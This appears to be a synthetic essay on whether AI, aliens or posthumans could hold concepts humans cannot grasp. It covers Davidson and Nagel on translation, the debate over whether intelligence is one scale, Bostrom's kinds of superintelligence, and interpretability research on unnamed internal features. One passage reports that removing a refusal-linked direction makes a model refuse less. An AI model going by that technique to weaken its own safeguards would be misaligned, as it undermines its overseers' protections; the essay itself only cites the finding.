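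### Total and partial failure

All this concerns total failure, in which we could translate no significant part of a language. In a partial failure, we could translate some of it. Davidson accepts that small failures make sense. One language may have a word with no equivalent in another, and a bilingual speaker can explain the gap because both languages describe the same surrounding things. Davidson also points out that people who report dramatic failures tend to explain very well what supposedly can't be translated. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that Hopi and English could not "be calibrated", and then used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant. The historian Thomas Kuhn described the science of earlier periods in modern terms.

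Kuhn later answered that a historian can learn the language of an old theory, as a child learns a first language, without being able to translate it. If he is right, some ideas are untranslatable, but anyone willing to study could still learn them, so they would exceed us only in the second sense.

Davidson thinks that even when translation only partly fails, nothing could settle whether other people have different concepts or merely different beliefs. Imagine that two of the humming creatures, in separate rooms, sort the same hundred pebbles into the same two heaps. Our chemists can find no difference between the heaps, but a month later every pebble in one of them has crumbled. We could say that the creatures have a concept we lack, or that they have our concepts and know something about pebbles that we don't. Davidson may be right that nothing settles which description is better, but either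 way the creatures have noticed something we missed.

This matters because the fourth sense of exceeding requires only one idea that no human can represent, not a wholly alien scheme. The mind that has this idea might agree with us about pebbles, heaps and almost everything else. Davidson's case against total failure of translation doesn't rule out such an idea. His account of partial failure makes it hard to say exactly when we have met one, which is a lesser problem.

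Davidson also leaves room for ideas that people can translate but not understand. Edward's *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* separates two claims. One is that any true sentence in another language can be translated into ours. The other is that people with minds like ours could conceive of whatever exists. Nagel treated Davidson as committed to both, but Davidson asserted only the first. A child can know every word of an explanation of a four-move checkmate and still not follow it. Davidson could likewise accept, consistently with his lecture, that superior beings might put their physics into English sentences that no English speaker could follow.

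### What evidence could support Nagel

Davidson's argument is about what we could have reason to believe. Nagel replies that reality may contain things we could never recognise. Thomas writes in *Interpreting Nagel Mind and Cosmos* that Nagel sees no reason to limit reality to what we can grasp. In Edward's reconstruction, the two sides disagree about how widely very general ideas, such as existence and truth, apply. Nagel thinks these ideas could apply to something even if we could form no other idea of it. His opponents think they apply only where our more specific ideas about what kinds of things there are also apply.

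Nagel's example of the nine-year-olds makes his view more plausible. But we can say what they are missing only because we know more than they do. Nobody has told us what we might be missing, so any evidence of it would have to be indirect.

Davidson dismisses one kind of indirect evidence for a language we can't translate. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. A Saturnian might then tell us that Plutonian is a language. Davidson thinks we would begin to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian correctly.

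That worry is reasonable on the first day. But suppose we have traded with Saturnians for fifty years, and our translations have hardly ever led to a wrong delivery. One of them now says that she reads Plutonian and can't put it into English. Davidson's own principle is that we should count speakers right in most matters, and it would be odd to abandon it for this one remark. She could also support her claim by listening to Plutonian broadcasts and telling us where Plutonian ships would be next week. If she was usually right, we would have good reason to think that Plutonian was a language. We would also learn that some Saturnian sentences can't be translated into English, since otherwise we could translate Plutonian into Saturnian and then into English.

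So we can describe evidence for Nagel's view, though nobody has any. Such evidence would also depend on an intermediary whom we understand fairly well.

### The lion

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. Just before this remark, he describes a traveller who has mastered the language of a country with very strange traditions and still can't understand the people. His point seems to be that understanding someone takes some familiarity with how they live, as well as a vocabulary. A lion might explain why it had let a gazelle go, and we might understand the words but miss the point. Still, people often quote the remark as if it proved that other minds are closed to us.

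Wittgenstein's remark doesn't show that nobody could translate the lion's sentences. He gives no argument for that, and an interpreter would have plenty to start with, since lions and people both know about thirst, heat, children and gazelles.

### Alien science

Beings from another planet might have much less in common with us than lions do. *Could we communicate with extraterrestrials?* (2016), a blog post about a paper by the philosopher André Kukla, explains that if the aliens' bodies, history and surroundings are nothing like ours, we may have no common ground from which to start learning their language. A popular answer is that we can start from science. Aliens live in the same universe, where atoms behave the same way, so their scientists should have made the same discoveries as ours.

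The philosopher Nicholas Rescher rejected this answer. In *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science* (1987), he argued that science comes from an interaction between nature and the people who study it, so a change in either would change the result. Aliens would study the same world but might ask about different parts of it, using different concepts. Intelligent creatures who lived in dark water under thick ice might know a great deal about currents and nothing about stars. He added in *Pluralism* that civilisations on Earth have already differed in what they chose to investigate.

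This falls far short of a science we could never understand. In *Extraterrestrial Science*, Rescher says we must presume that the science of remote aliens would be inaccessible to us from our own position, and he compares it with the science of the remote future. The comparison makes his conclusion less drastic. A physicist in 1700 could not have understood a modern paper on quantum mechanics, but later physicists came to understand the subject step by step. People might come to understand alien science in the same way, especially if the aliens were willing to teach them.

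In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, predicted that we could talk to aliens who were willing to cooperate, because they would think in ways similar to ours. He argued that every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, so it needs some way to represent things, causes and goals. He also argued that some useful ideas are so much simpler than any alternative that every evolving intelligence will come across them.

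Minsky based the second reason on an experiment. With his student Daniel Bobrow, he went through the simplest Turing machines, starting with those that had the fewest rules. Of the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased whatever was on the tape, and most repeated the same steps forever. The few that did something interesting all repeatedly made a row of symbols one symbol longer, which is a simple form of counting. Minsky inferred that any other way to count would turn up only among much more complicated machines, so a mind that tried simple ideas first would find our way long before an alternative.

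He also argued that nobody can make small changes to arithmetic. Suppose we leave out the number 4 and say that two and two make 5. Then 5 has to be even, so 7 and 9 must be even too, and once we have repaired everything we have only given the old numbers new names. Or suppose we treat 139 and 145 as the same number. Then 6 equals 0, and 4 plus 5 makes 3. Minsky called such systems useless for keeping track of real things. That is too strong, because a clock uses this kind of arithmetic, and on it five hours after ten is three. But a shepherd who counted sheep this way could lose six without the count changing.

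Minsky's experiment supports less than he wanted because he ranked machines by how many rules they need in a notation that Turing based on human calculation. An idea that is simple in that notation might be complicated for a mind built in another way. Minsky saw a similar problem with relying on our own sense of what is simple. He wrote that standing on two feet feels easy because we don't notice the complex machinery in the brain that does it, and that some aliens might find our ability to stand astonishing.

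Minsky has a better argument that aliens would divide the world into objects. He points out that a scene with fifty features contains about a quadrillion combinations of them, so a creature that perceived only whole scenes would never meet the same one twice and could never learn from experience. This is a good argument, but aliens might still divide the world differently than we do. The creatures under the ice might treat eddies as their basic objects, even though two eddies can merge into one, but they would presumably still want to count separate things such as their children.

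In *The Realm of Facts*, Rescher (2020) also considers limited resources but draws a different lesson. He points out that knowledge takes time and effort, and that people generally don't count the hairs in their eyebrows because the answer isn't worth the trouble. A species whose health depended on the number would have a science of eyebrows that we would find very strange. Rescher therefore seems to be right about what aliens might study. But this species would still need arithmetic to count the hairs, so Minsky also seems to be right about at least one tool aliens would use.

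A few shared tools might not be enough for conversation. Minsky hoped that Lincos could make it possible. The mathematician Hans Freudenthal designed this language for talking to aliens, and it begins with elementary mathematics and builds up to social life. But Minsky called his own arguments very weak and expected them to fail for complicated ideas with many alternatives. He also conceded that they may apply only to the early stages of a mind's development, when it is still concerned with surviving and controlling its surroundings. Beings far more advanced than us, which could include a superintelligence, might have concerns we couldn't understand, although we might still recognise how they kept track of time and space.

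More recent writers have asked whether aliens need science. The physicist Daniel Whiteson (2026), in *Do aliens do physics?*, suggests that aliens might understand time and causation differently and might develop technology without any theory behind it. Whiteson and Warner, in *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, ask whether an advanced species might not have the job of scientist. People made cheese and beer for thousands of years before anyone knew about microbes, but a spaceship is harder to make, and it is difficult to see how anyone could build one by trial and error without learning to calculate.

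### Minds that descend from ours

The same dispute continues over posthumans, beings that might come from humans or human technology but no longer belong to human society. The philosopher David Roden, in *Posthuman Life* (2014), rejects the assumption that we must be able to interpret any such being. To know that in advance, we would have to know what every possible mind needs, and Roden doubts that we know even our own minds well enough to say. For example, people can tell two very similar shades of red apart when they see them side by side, but can't recognise either one alone the next day. If our experience contains more than we can identify or describe, looking inward is a poor way to discover the rules for all minds. Roden thinks we could find out what posthumans are like only by meeting or making some.

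Roden has also described beings that could change any part of themselves at will. We predict what people will do from their beliefs and desires, which works because these usually last for a while. If a being could rewrite all of its beliefs and desires within a second, describing it in those terms might be useless to both it and us. Nobody knows whether such a being could stay stable long enough to do anything. Roden's argument means we can't be certain that posthumans would make sense to us, but it gives us no reason to expect that they wouldn't.

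Reza Negarestani takes nearly the opposite view in *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018). He holds that general intelligence depends on norms of reasoning that thinkers can share. To have a concept is to know what follows from it, what would count against it and when to withdraw a claim that uses it. People learn this from others who correct them. A machine could learn it too, in Negarestani's view, but it would then be joining a practice open to anyone who can reason. A machine that took no part in any such practice might be very powerful, but he would not call it a general intelligence.

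This may only settle how to use a word. If a machine outside all our practices could redirect rivers and defeat armies, people would want to know what it would do next, whatever philosophers called it. Negarestani could reply that the machine would need to correct its own mistakes to do such things reliably, and that correcting mistakes already involves norms. That seems right, but we might not be able to share its norms.

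Negarestani also thinks that reasoners can revise their norms and may end up very different from humans. Each generation might explain its changes to the one before, and the hundredth might still make no sense to the first. This is the chain of Saturnians and Plutonians again, spread over time. Shared norms at each step don't guarantee that the first and last generations could understand each other.

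### Signs of thought without translation

People who came across something they couldn't translate might first look for structure in its signals, but structure alone is poor evidence of intelligence. In 1967 the astronomer Jocelyn Bell Burnell noticed radio pulses from space so regular that her group jokingly labelled the source LGM, for "little green men". The source turned out to be a spinning star. People could also mistake a message for noise, because a well-encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key.

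Control over the surroundings is better evidence. In Lem's *Solaris*, the planet circles two suns and ought to have an unstable orbit, but its ocean keeps it steady. This persuades many of the scientists that the ocean is more than a chemical curiosity. Minsky would want to know more, because he looks for the ability to solve new and difficult problems quickly. Coral reefs are larger than the pyramids, but he doesn't think that coral solves building problems, since evolution found the method very slowly and coral can't use it for anything else.

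Scientists could test that on the ocean by using rockets to push the planet in ways it had never been pushed before. If the ocean corrected the orbit within days, and used a different method each time, an inherited reflex would be an unlikely explanation. If it began correcting the orbit before the rockets fired, it would also seem to be predicting what the scientists would do.

Davidson would answer that when we say the ocean is protecting its orbit, we credit it with a goal and some information about rockets, so we have already begun to interpret it. But we would still have interpreted very little. A beginner watching a grandmaster can tell that she is trying to win, and can predict that she will, without being able to predict or explain any of her moves. The ocean could be much harder to understand than the grandmaster, since the beginner at least knows the rules of chess.

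Davidson would probably say that one goal isn't enough, because nobody can have a belief about rockets without many other beliefs about things like metal and motion. He held elsewhere that creatures without language have no beliefs. Most dog owners would disagree, because they are confident that their dog believes its lead is in the cupboard, though they couldn't say exactly what a cupboard is to a dog. If that confidence is reasonable, people could also have good reason to believe that the ocean thinks, even if they understood almost none of its thoughts.

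They would have no such reason if the ocean thought without ever moving anything. Nagel could still say it might be thinking, but no observation would show whether he was right.

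## Whether intelligence is a single scale

People who predict that AI will pass human intelligence seem to assume a scale on which very different minds have a place, with humans somewhere in the middle. The scientists in *Solaris* would seem to assume the same if they decided that the ocean was more intelligent than they were. Some critics think there is no such scale, so the prediction about AI makes little sense.

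The psychologist Steven Pinker made this objection in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), after Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had challenged him to debate the dangers of AI. In a passage quoted in Alexander's reply, Pinker complains that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as an amount of power, which increases from animals through dull and clever humans to machines and ends in omniscience. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is "good at solving some problems but not others". Pinker continued the exchange in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). The objection is phrased as "Smarter at what?" in Robbins's satire of the exchange, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026).

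Pinker also says that any system needs observation and experiment to learn about the world. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine could be omniscient, since no amount of thinking would reveal how many moons circle a planet that nobody has observed. But new ideas don't always need new observations. Astronomers had known for over fifty years that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory before Einstein explained why.

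The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that there is no correct way to add up abilities. If there were, the objection about scales would fail. They imagine sorting all mental tasks into types, weighting each type by importance, and combining a system's results into one number. Someone else could just as reasonably choose different weights and get a very different number.

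### Two systems and three abilities

Suppose two AI systems take tests in translation, chemistry and planning, and get these scores out of 100:

| | Translation | Chemistry | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| System B | 80 | 70 | 55 |

B dominates A because it does better on every test. It comes out ahead however we weight the tests, so we don't need to know how a mark in chemistry compares with a mark in translation.

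Suppose B gets only 30 for planning. If the three tests count equally, B still leads, averaging 60 to A's 50. But if planning counts for 80 per cent and the other two tests for 10 per cent each, A leads by 43 to 39. B would be the better choice for translation, though A would probably be better for evacuating a town. Unless something determines how much each test counts, neither system is more intelligent than the other.

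Many disagreements about real systems look like this second case. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) contrasts the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Hinton believes that language models understand language as people do, while LeCun has said that AI systems are not as smart as a household cat, because they plan and reason badly. Nguyen thinks that such verdicts concern different facets of intelligence, and that people would argue less if each facet had its own word. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls a similar disagreement in an email discussion of the language model GPT-3, where Pinker was more impressed by its blunders, and Aaronson and Alexander by its abilities.

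So Pinker's objection works when each side is better at something, but not when one side dominates. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, mocks people who overlook this by pretending to show that no machine could ever be larger than a human. In Alexander's retelling, the mock argument is that size isn't a single quantity, because some people are tall and thin, others are short and fat, and a snake can be very long but only a few inches high. Yet a cruise ship is obviously bigger than a person. Alexander explains this by saying that words like "big" are unclear in close cases and clear in extreme ones. But the ship is also longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so it dominates. The parody shows that something could be clearly more intelligent than us even without a single scale. It doesn't show whether AI will dominate us or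 exceed us only in some abilities.

Superintelligence doesn't need a single scale either. Bostrom, as quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, defines it as greatly outdoing people "in virtually all domains of interest". This is close to dominance, except that "virtually" allows a few failures and "of interest" leaves out tasks that nobody cares about. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would call the choice of tasks anthropocentric, since dolphins might care about different ones. That matters for a general theory of intelligence, but people who worry that machines will take their jobs or defeat them in a war have good reason to care mainly about human tasks.

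Predicting how much more intelligent machines will become requires more than a ranking. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* criticises Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for writing about "linearly increasing intelligence", a phrase that only makes sense if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts. Geologists rank minerals by which ones can scratch others, and give diamond 10 and corundum 9. But diamond is several times harder than corundum by other measures, so the numbers give only the order. If the same is true of intelligence, as it may be, nobody could say that a machine was twice as intelligent as a person, but it could still be more intelligent.

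### Why abilities rise together

Alexander also argues that abilities rise and fall together, so cases like the second one should become rarer as AI improves. People who know many words, for example, tend to be good at remembering strings of digits. Psychologists summarise such correlations in a single number called *g*, or general intelligence, which is the basis of IQ tests.

Pinker accepts that *g* exists, but he had already rejected this use of it in a 2022 exchange with Aaronson. Richard Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"* quotes him calling *g* "completely irrelevant to AI" because it measures differences among humans within a narrow range. He compared it to an overall score in the pentathlon. Good swimmers may also tend to be good fencers, he argued, but that doesn't explain how bodies work, and extrapolating from it to a superathlete would be fantasy.

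Alexander replies that the pattern isn't unique to humans. Researchers have found something like *g* in rats and in comparisons between species. One of the studies he cites, by Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011), collected published reports of tool use, innovation, deception and other behaviour in 62 primate species. Species with many reports of one behaviour tended to have many reports of the others, even after the researchers adjusted for how much each species had been studied.

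Alexander suggests that an animal's general intelligence may depend on little more than its number of neurons. This can't be true of neurons in the whole brain, since elephants have about three times as many as people. It is more plausible for neurons in the cerebral cortex, where people have more than elephants. He admits that the idea is speculative, and his main argument doesn't depend on it.

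His evidence about AI matters more. He cites a study by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests from grammar to programming, so a model that does better than others on one test usually does better on the rest.

In a primary school, height, vocabulary and running speed also rise together, because they all increase with age. A single number, age, accounts for much of the difference between five-year-olds and eleven-year-olds, and predicts that next year the children will be taller and faster and know more words. But it doesn't help compare a child with a horse, because a horse runs faster than any of the children but can't read.

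Language models differ largely in how much computing and text went into their training, which plays a role similar to age. So the single factor supports Alexander's prediction that the next model will be better than the last at most things. But it describes only how models differ from each other, so it doesn't put models and humans on one scale.

Alexander accepts that today's systems are better than people at some things and worse at others. He expects this to be temporary, because if every ability keeps improving, even the weakest will eventually overtake ours. Machines would then be better than people at everything, whether or not intelligence is a single scale. But every ability would have to keep improving for long enough. The unexplained 20 per cent of the variation means some abilities could lag, and the tests cover only abilities that someone has thought to test.

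Alexander reminds Pinker of some failed predictions about earlier models and says that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just below the human level. He is right that Pinker's point about mechanisms doesn't give one. But having no reason to expect a limit there is only weak evidence that every ability will exceed the human level.

### A scale for every possible mind

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define a scale that would apply to anything capable of acting. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

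Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, and Υ(π) is its intelligence. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, such as a game of noughts and crosses or a maze with food in it. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces μ.

The agent's intelligence is therefore the sum of its performance across all environments, with simpler ones given more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1 in 1,024. One that takes 20 bits has a weight of about 1 in a million, so doing well in it adds very little to the total.

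Nobody can calculate the exact result, because no general method finds the shortest program for every environment. The weights are also less neutral than they look, because a program's length depends on the programming language. In a language with chess built in, a world consisting of a chessboard would have a very short program and therefore a large weight, so chess programs would score higher. Jan Leike and Hutter concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this makes the measure entirely subjective.

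They also proved that no agent dominates any other across all these environments, because for any way of behaving, some possible environment rewards exactly that behaviour and nothing else. Even a machine that beat us at everything on Earth would lose to a newborn baby in an environment that rewarded only crying. So Chilson and Schwitzgebel were right that nobody can say one mind is better than another without first choosing which environments matter.

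An agent could score high on this scale without having any unfamiliar concepts, because the score depends only on rewards. An agent that had memorised the best move in every position would score as well as one that understood the game. New concepts might be the only practical way to reach a very high score, but that would need a separate argument.

Other definitions would rank the same systems differently. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* describes a proposal by the AI researcher François Chollet to define intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, since even a poor learner can perform well after a lot of practice. AlphaZero would do badly by this measure because it needed tens of millions of practice games to master chess, yet it developed ideas that were new to grandmasters.

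### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

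Speed alone doesn't imply ideas that people couldn't understand. Bostrom imagines a copy of a human brain that runs ten thousand times faster and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Its supervisor could read the thesis, but after a year the copy would have done ten thousand years of thinking, and its latest work might depend on more earlier results than anyone could read in a lifetime. People could still learn any part of that work, so it would exceed them only in the third sense, by being too long or intricate to hold in mind.

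Much the same is true of a collective whose members think like people, since each member could explain its share of the work to us. Such a collective might cause trouble for human institutions long before it had any idea strange in itself.

A quality superintelligence comes closest to the fourth sense, in which no human could represent the idea at all. Bostrom points out that some people lack particular mental talents without being generally unintelligent. People with congenital amusia, for instance, can have normal hearing but be unable to recognise a familiar tune. He suggests that there may be talents no human has, and that a mind with them could do things we can't. This version of superintelligence depends very little on intelligence being a single scale, because such a mind would have different talents rather than more of the ones we have.

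But someone who lacks a talent can sometimes still learn the concepts that go with it. A person who can't recognise tunes can read two scores, see that the notes differ, and learn why one melody sounds unfinished. Some talents might give those who have them ideas that nobody else could reach indirectly, but Bostrom's examples don't establish that any would.

He also argues that each form could eventually produce the others, much as Good expected clever machines to design cleverer ones. If so, a machine that at first exceeded us only in speed might later exceed us in other ways.

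### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel take a position between Pinker and Alexander. They agree with Pinker that no single number measures intelligence, but don't think this rules out outstanding machine intelligence. They expect AI to have "strange intelligence": it will be far better than people at some things and far worse at others, and will mix brilliance with silly mistakes even within one subject. Nguyen gives the example of AI systems that could solve research-level mathematics problems but claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9.

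Such a mistake would be alarming in a human mathematician, because people who can do advanced mathematics can almost always compare decimals. We can infer much less from it in a strange intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that failing an easy task doesn't show that a system lacks great general intelligence. They apply the same caution to success, so a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine can do much besides IQ tests. Both conclusions seem sound, although the correlations Alexander describes mean that one good result is at least some evidence of others.

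If AI is strange in this way, there may be no moment at which it passes us. On a single scale, a system that gradually overtakes another must at some point equal it. But system A in the second example could improve until it dominated B without ever having been B's equal, and for much of that time neither would have ranked above the other. Machines might likewise go from being worse than people at most things to being better at most things, with many years in between when either could reasonably be called ahead.

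Strange intelligence could include unfamiliar concepts well before the end of that period. AlphaZero can only play board games, and hardly anyone would call it more intelligent than a grandmaster, but grandmasters could still learn from it. A machine with an idea that no human could ever learn might be just as limited in other ways, so it wouldn't need to rank above us on any general scale.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that better performance will bring much conceptual novelty. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) points out that present systems improve at goals people give them, such as predicting the next word or winning a game. He asks what goal of this kind could have led to the discovery of calculus or evolution. AlphaZero is a small counterexample, because it found new ideas in chess even though its only goal was to win. But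 those ideas stayed within the rules of the game, and inventing calculus took much more than finding new ideas within fixed rules.

Klainerman also mentions Niels Henrik Abel and Évariste Galois. Abel proved that no general formula built from ordinary arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Galois then explained which equations can be solved this way, using the symmetries among their solutions, and his idea transformed algebra. Both would have received full marks on an examination that asked only whether the general formula exists. A machine could get full marks on every examination we set, and so come top of any scale built from them, by using methods already in our textbooks.

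## Distinctions inside AI models that have no human name

Two machines could both get full marks on an exam, one using textbook methods and the other using ideas nobody has thought of. Researchers would have to look inside the machines to tell them apart. Interpretability research tries to find out what an AI model's internal states represent and do, and some of its results bear on whether models use distinctions that people have no word for.

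### Numbers that stand for things

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then adjusts these numbers in turn. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that at the first layer the list records little more than which token it represents. By the last layer, the model can use the list to calculate how likely each possible next token is. Anything the model computes in between must be encoded somewhere in these numbers.

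Suppose the list had only two numbers. We could plot each state as a point on a map, with the first number showing how far east it is and the second how far north. A region or a direction on the map might stand for something. For example, the states for plural nouns might all lie in one corner, and ruder texts might give states further to the north-east. Adding the two numbers would then give a rough score for rudeness, so (3, 4) would score 7 and (1, 0) would score 1. Real models have thousands of numbers in each list, but researchers score a state along a direction in much the same way, by multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results.

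Pierucci and colleagues describe several such discoveries. Researchers found a direction in a model's internal state linked to refusing requests. Removing it made the model refuse much less often, and adding it made the model refuse more. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which they use for calculations with dates. Other researchers have found that small experimental networks can represent more features than there are numbers in their internal state, by letting the directions overlap.

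### Finding a distinction without understanding it

A researcher can study a direction without knowing what it represents. She can record where it is, which texts activate it, and what the model does differently when she strengthens it. Pierucci and colleagues call this experimental identification, and they separate it from semantic interpretation, which means saying in human terms what the direction represents. Researchers have done both for the refusal direction. *Xeno-Interpretability* claims that experimental identification may be all they ever manage for some other directions.

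The paper uses M for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, H for those that people can adequately relate to human concepts, and X for the rest, called xeno-representations. Since X is defined as whatever remains, it could be empty.

Nobody has confirmed a xeno-representation so far, and Pierucci and colleagues think this is partly because of how people search. To find how a model represents cheerfulness, for example, a researcher usually labels some texts as cheerful and others as gloomy, then looks for a direction that separates them. This method can't reveal a distinction for which she has no label, but that limitation is not evidence that such distinctions exist.

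Some methods don't start from labels. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that one of these also found patterns people could interpret. But researchers tend to judge such methods by whether they can name the results, so the unnamed patterns get less attention. H is also unlikely to be small in language models, because they learn mostly from what people have written.

Names can also make a distinction seem more familiar than it is. In 2017 OpenAI reported that a single number in a neural network rose and fell with how positive a text was, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suggest giving the neuron a new name, because it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

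People can also use the distinctions some systems make before they can name them. An electronic nose records how an array of gas sensors reacts to a smell over time, and a neural network can learn to sort smells from these recordings. The dimensions it sorts them by needn't match any human category. A chemist might still find out what those dimensions are, just as physicists found out what X-rays are without being able to see them.

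The contents of X depend on whether H includes only the concepts people have now or also those they could learn. If H includes only present concepts, AlphaZero's new ideas belonged to X until grandmasters learned them, and some members of X exceed us only in the second sense. Pierucci and colleagues clearly intend H to include learnable concepts too, because they contrast xeno-representations with ideas that people can understand once told. Yet in one of their invented examples, distant words in a text are more likely to share a letter, and they admit that people could describe this strange but simple pattern completely.

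A harder example is a single feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a surprising cadence in music, an exception to a legal rule and a late branch in a computer program. We might call it broken expectation, though the model might be using a more exact distinction that we lack. A more ordinary explanation is that the directions of several familiar features overlap. Researchers would have to rule this out before claiming to have found an unfamiliar concept.

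### The argument from counting

Pierucci and colleagues also argue that a model has more possible internal distinctions than anyone could describe. The argument has four steps:

1. If the numbers in a model's state can take any value on a continuous scale, there are infinitely many possible states.
2. A property divides the states into those that have it and those that don't. So every set of states, however arbitrary, is a possible property.
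3. A description in words, symbols or computer code is a finite string of characters. We could put all such strings in a numbered list, starting with the shortest.
4. No numbered list can cover every set of states, so some properties have no description.

The fourth step comes from the mathematician Georg Cantor. Suppose someone claims to have a numbered list of all the properties. We pick a first state, a second state and so on, and define a new property. The first state has it exactly when that state lacks the first property on the list, the second state has it exactly when that state lacks the second, and so on. The new property differs from every listed property in at least one state, so the list was incomplete.

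We have just described a property that has no description in the language. This is possible because our description relies on knowing which property every string in the language picks out, and the language can't define that for all of its own strings without contradiction.

The mathematics is sound, but most of the sets of states it counts are arbitrary, as if chosen by tossing a coin for each state, and nothing in the model depends on them. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and they count a structure as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and affects what the model does.

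That requirement weakens the argument more than they suggest. A model is a finite file of numbers and a short program that uses them. If the model uses a distinction, its arithmetic must draw that distinction. We can therefore describe it as "the states in which this part of the calculation gives a result above 3" and attach the file. This description may be useless for understanding the model, but it is finite. So the model can't use any property that has no finite description.

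Real computers also store each number with limited precision, so a model has a finite number of possible states. Suppose its whole state consists of 10 bits, each 0 or 1. It then has 2^10, or 1,024, possible states. A property is either true or false of each state, so there are 2^1024 possible properties, a number with 309 digits. Anyone could describe any one of them by writing down whether it is true or false of each of the 1,024 states.

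Most of the 2^1024 properties have no description much shorter than 1,024 bits. There are fewer than 2^1014 strings shorter than 1,014 bits, which is enough to name fewer than one property in 1,024. So at least 99.9 per cent of the properties need 1,014 bits or more, whatever language we use. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) gives the general rule that at most a fraction 2^(−c) of strings can be shortened by more than c bits.

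A description of 1,014 bits is only about 127 characters, the length of an ordinary sentence. But the length doubles with each bit added to the state. For a 100-bit state, describing a typical property would take about 10^30 bits, far more than all the world's computers could store. So in a real machine, such properties are too long to describe rather than inexpressible, and the argument supports the third sense of exceeding rather than the fourth.

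Even this overstates the difficulty, because the distinctions a model uses are not typical properties. Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google, consists of about four billion numbers, which take up about eight gigabytes at two bytes each. We could describe any distinction it uses in little more than that. Nobody could keep eight gigabytes in mind, but some of the distinctions may also have one-line descriptions, though a counting argument doesn't show how many.

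The length of a description also depends on the listener. Hu points out that a few examples are usually enough to teach someone what an avocado is, but explaining horses to people who have never seen one takes much longer. Hu measures how much information it takes to pass on an idea by the length of the shortest program that would produce it from what the listener already knows. A distinction that takes gigabytes to specify from scratch might therefore take only a sentence or a few well-chosen examples for someone with the right background.

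### How to search for one

Pierucci and colleagues say that their examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical, and that whether trained models contain any is an empirical question. They suggest starting the search from the model. Researchers would first find an internal structure that recurs across many different texts, then strengthen it or replace it with a reference value and measure whether the model's behavior changed.

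Any large disturbance can change what a model writes, so researchers would also make equally large changes in random directions for comparison. They would repeat the test on new data, because trying thousands of directions will produce a striking effect by chance. They would try to interpret the structure only after these checks. A good candidate for a distinction with no human name would keep having the same effects, while every label proposed for it fit poorly or differed from the others.

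The tests of cause and effect are sensible. The last criterion is much weaker, because labels may also disagree when the labelling method is poor or when the structure mixes several familiar ideas. Pierucci and colleagues don't want to call anything permanently unknowable, and they hope for partial translation and perhaps full understanding later. Someone might explain a structure within a year of its meeting all their criteria.

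### Teaching chess ideas without names

Schut and colleagues followed a similar plan with AlphaZero, then tried to teach people what they found. They first compared how its network responded to its own games and to games between grandmasters, by counting the independent directions each set of games used. In one late layer, whose state consists of 16,384 numbers, the grandmasters' games used 7,857 directions and AlphaZero's used 8,269, about 5 per cent more. The positions in AlphaZero's games were not more varied by the same measure, so the difference came from how the network processed them. Some of the extra directions may mean nothing, but they gave the researchers a reason to look for new ideas in that layer.

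They then tested whether each candidate idea could help an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improve. This student learned more from positions that illustrated the idea than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The teaching test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and a novelty test eliminated 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving fewer than 18 in every 1,000.

Many of the other 98 per cent were probably noise, or chess that the student already knew. The figures don't show how many, if any, were ideas that examples can't convey.

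The grandmasters' results improved on eight of the 13 ideas they studied, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaZero's answers may simply have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. The experiment with the AI student included random lessons to help separate learning an idea from general improvement, but the experiment with the grandmasters had no such comparison.

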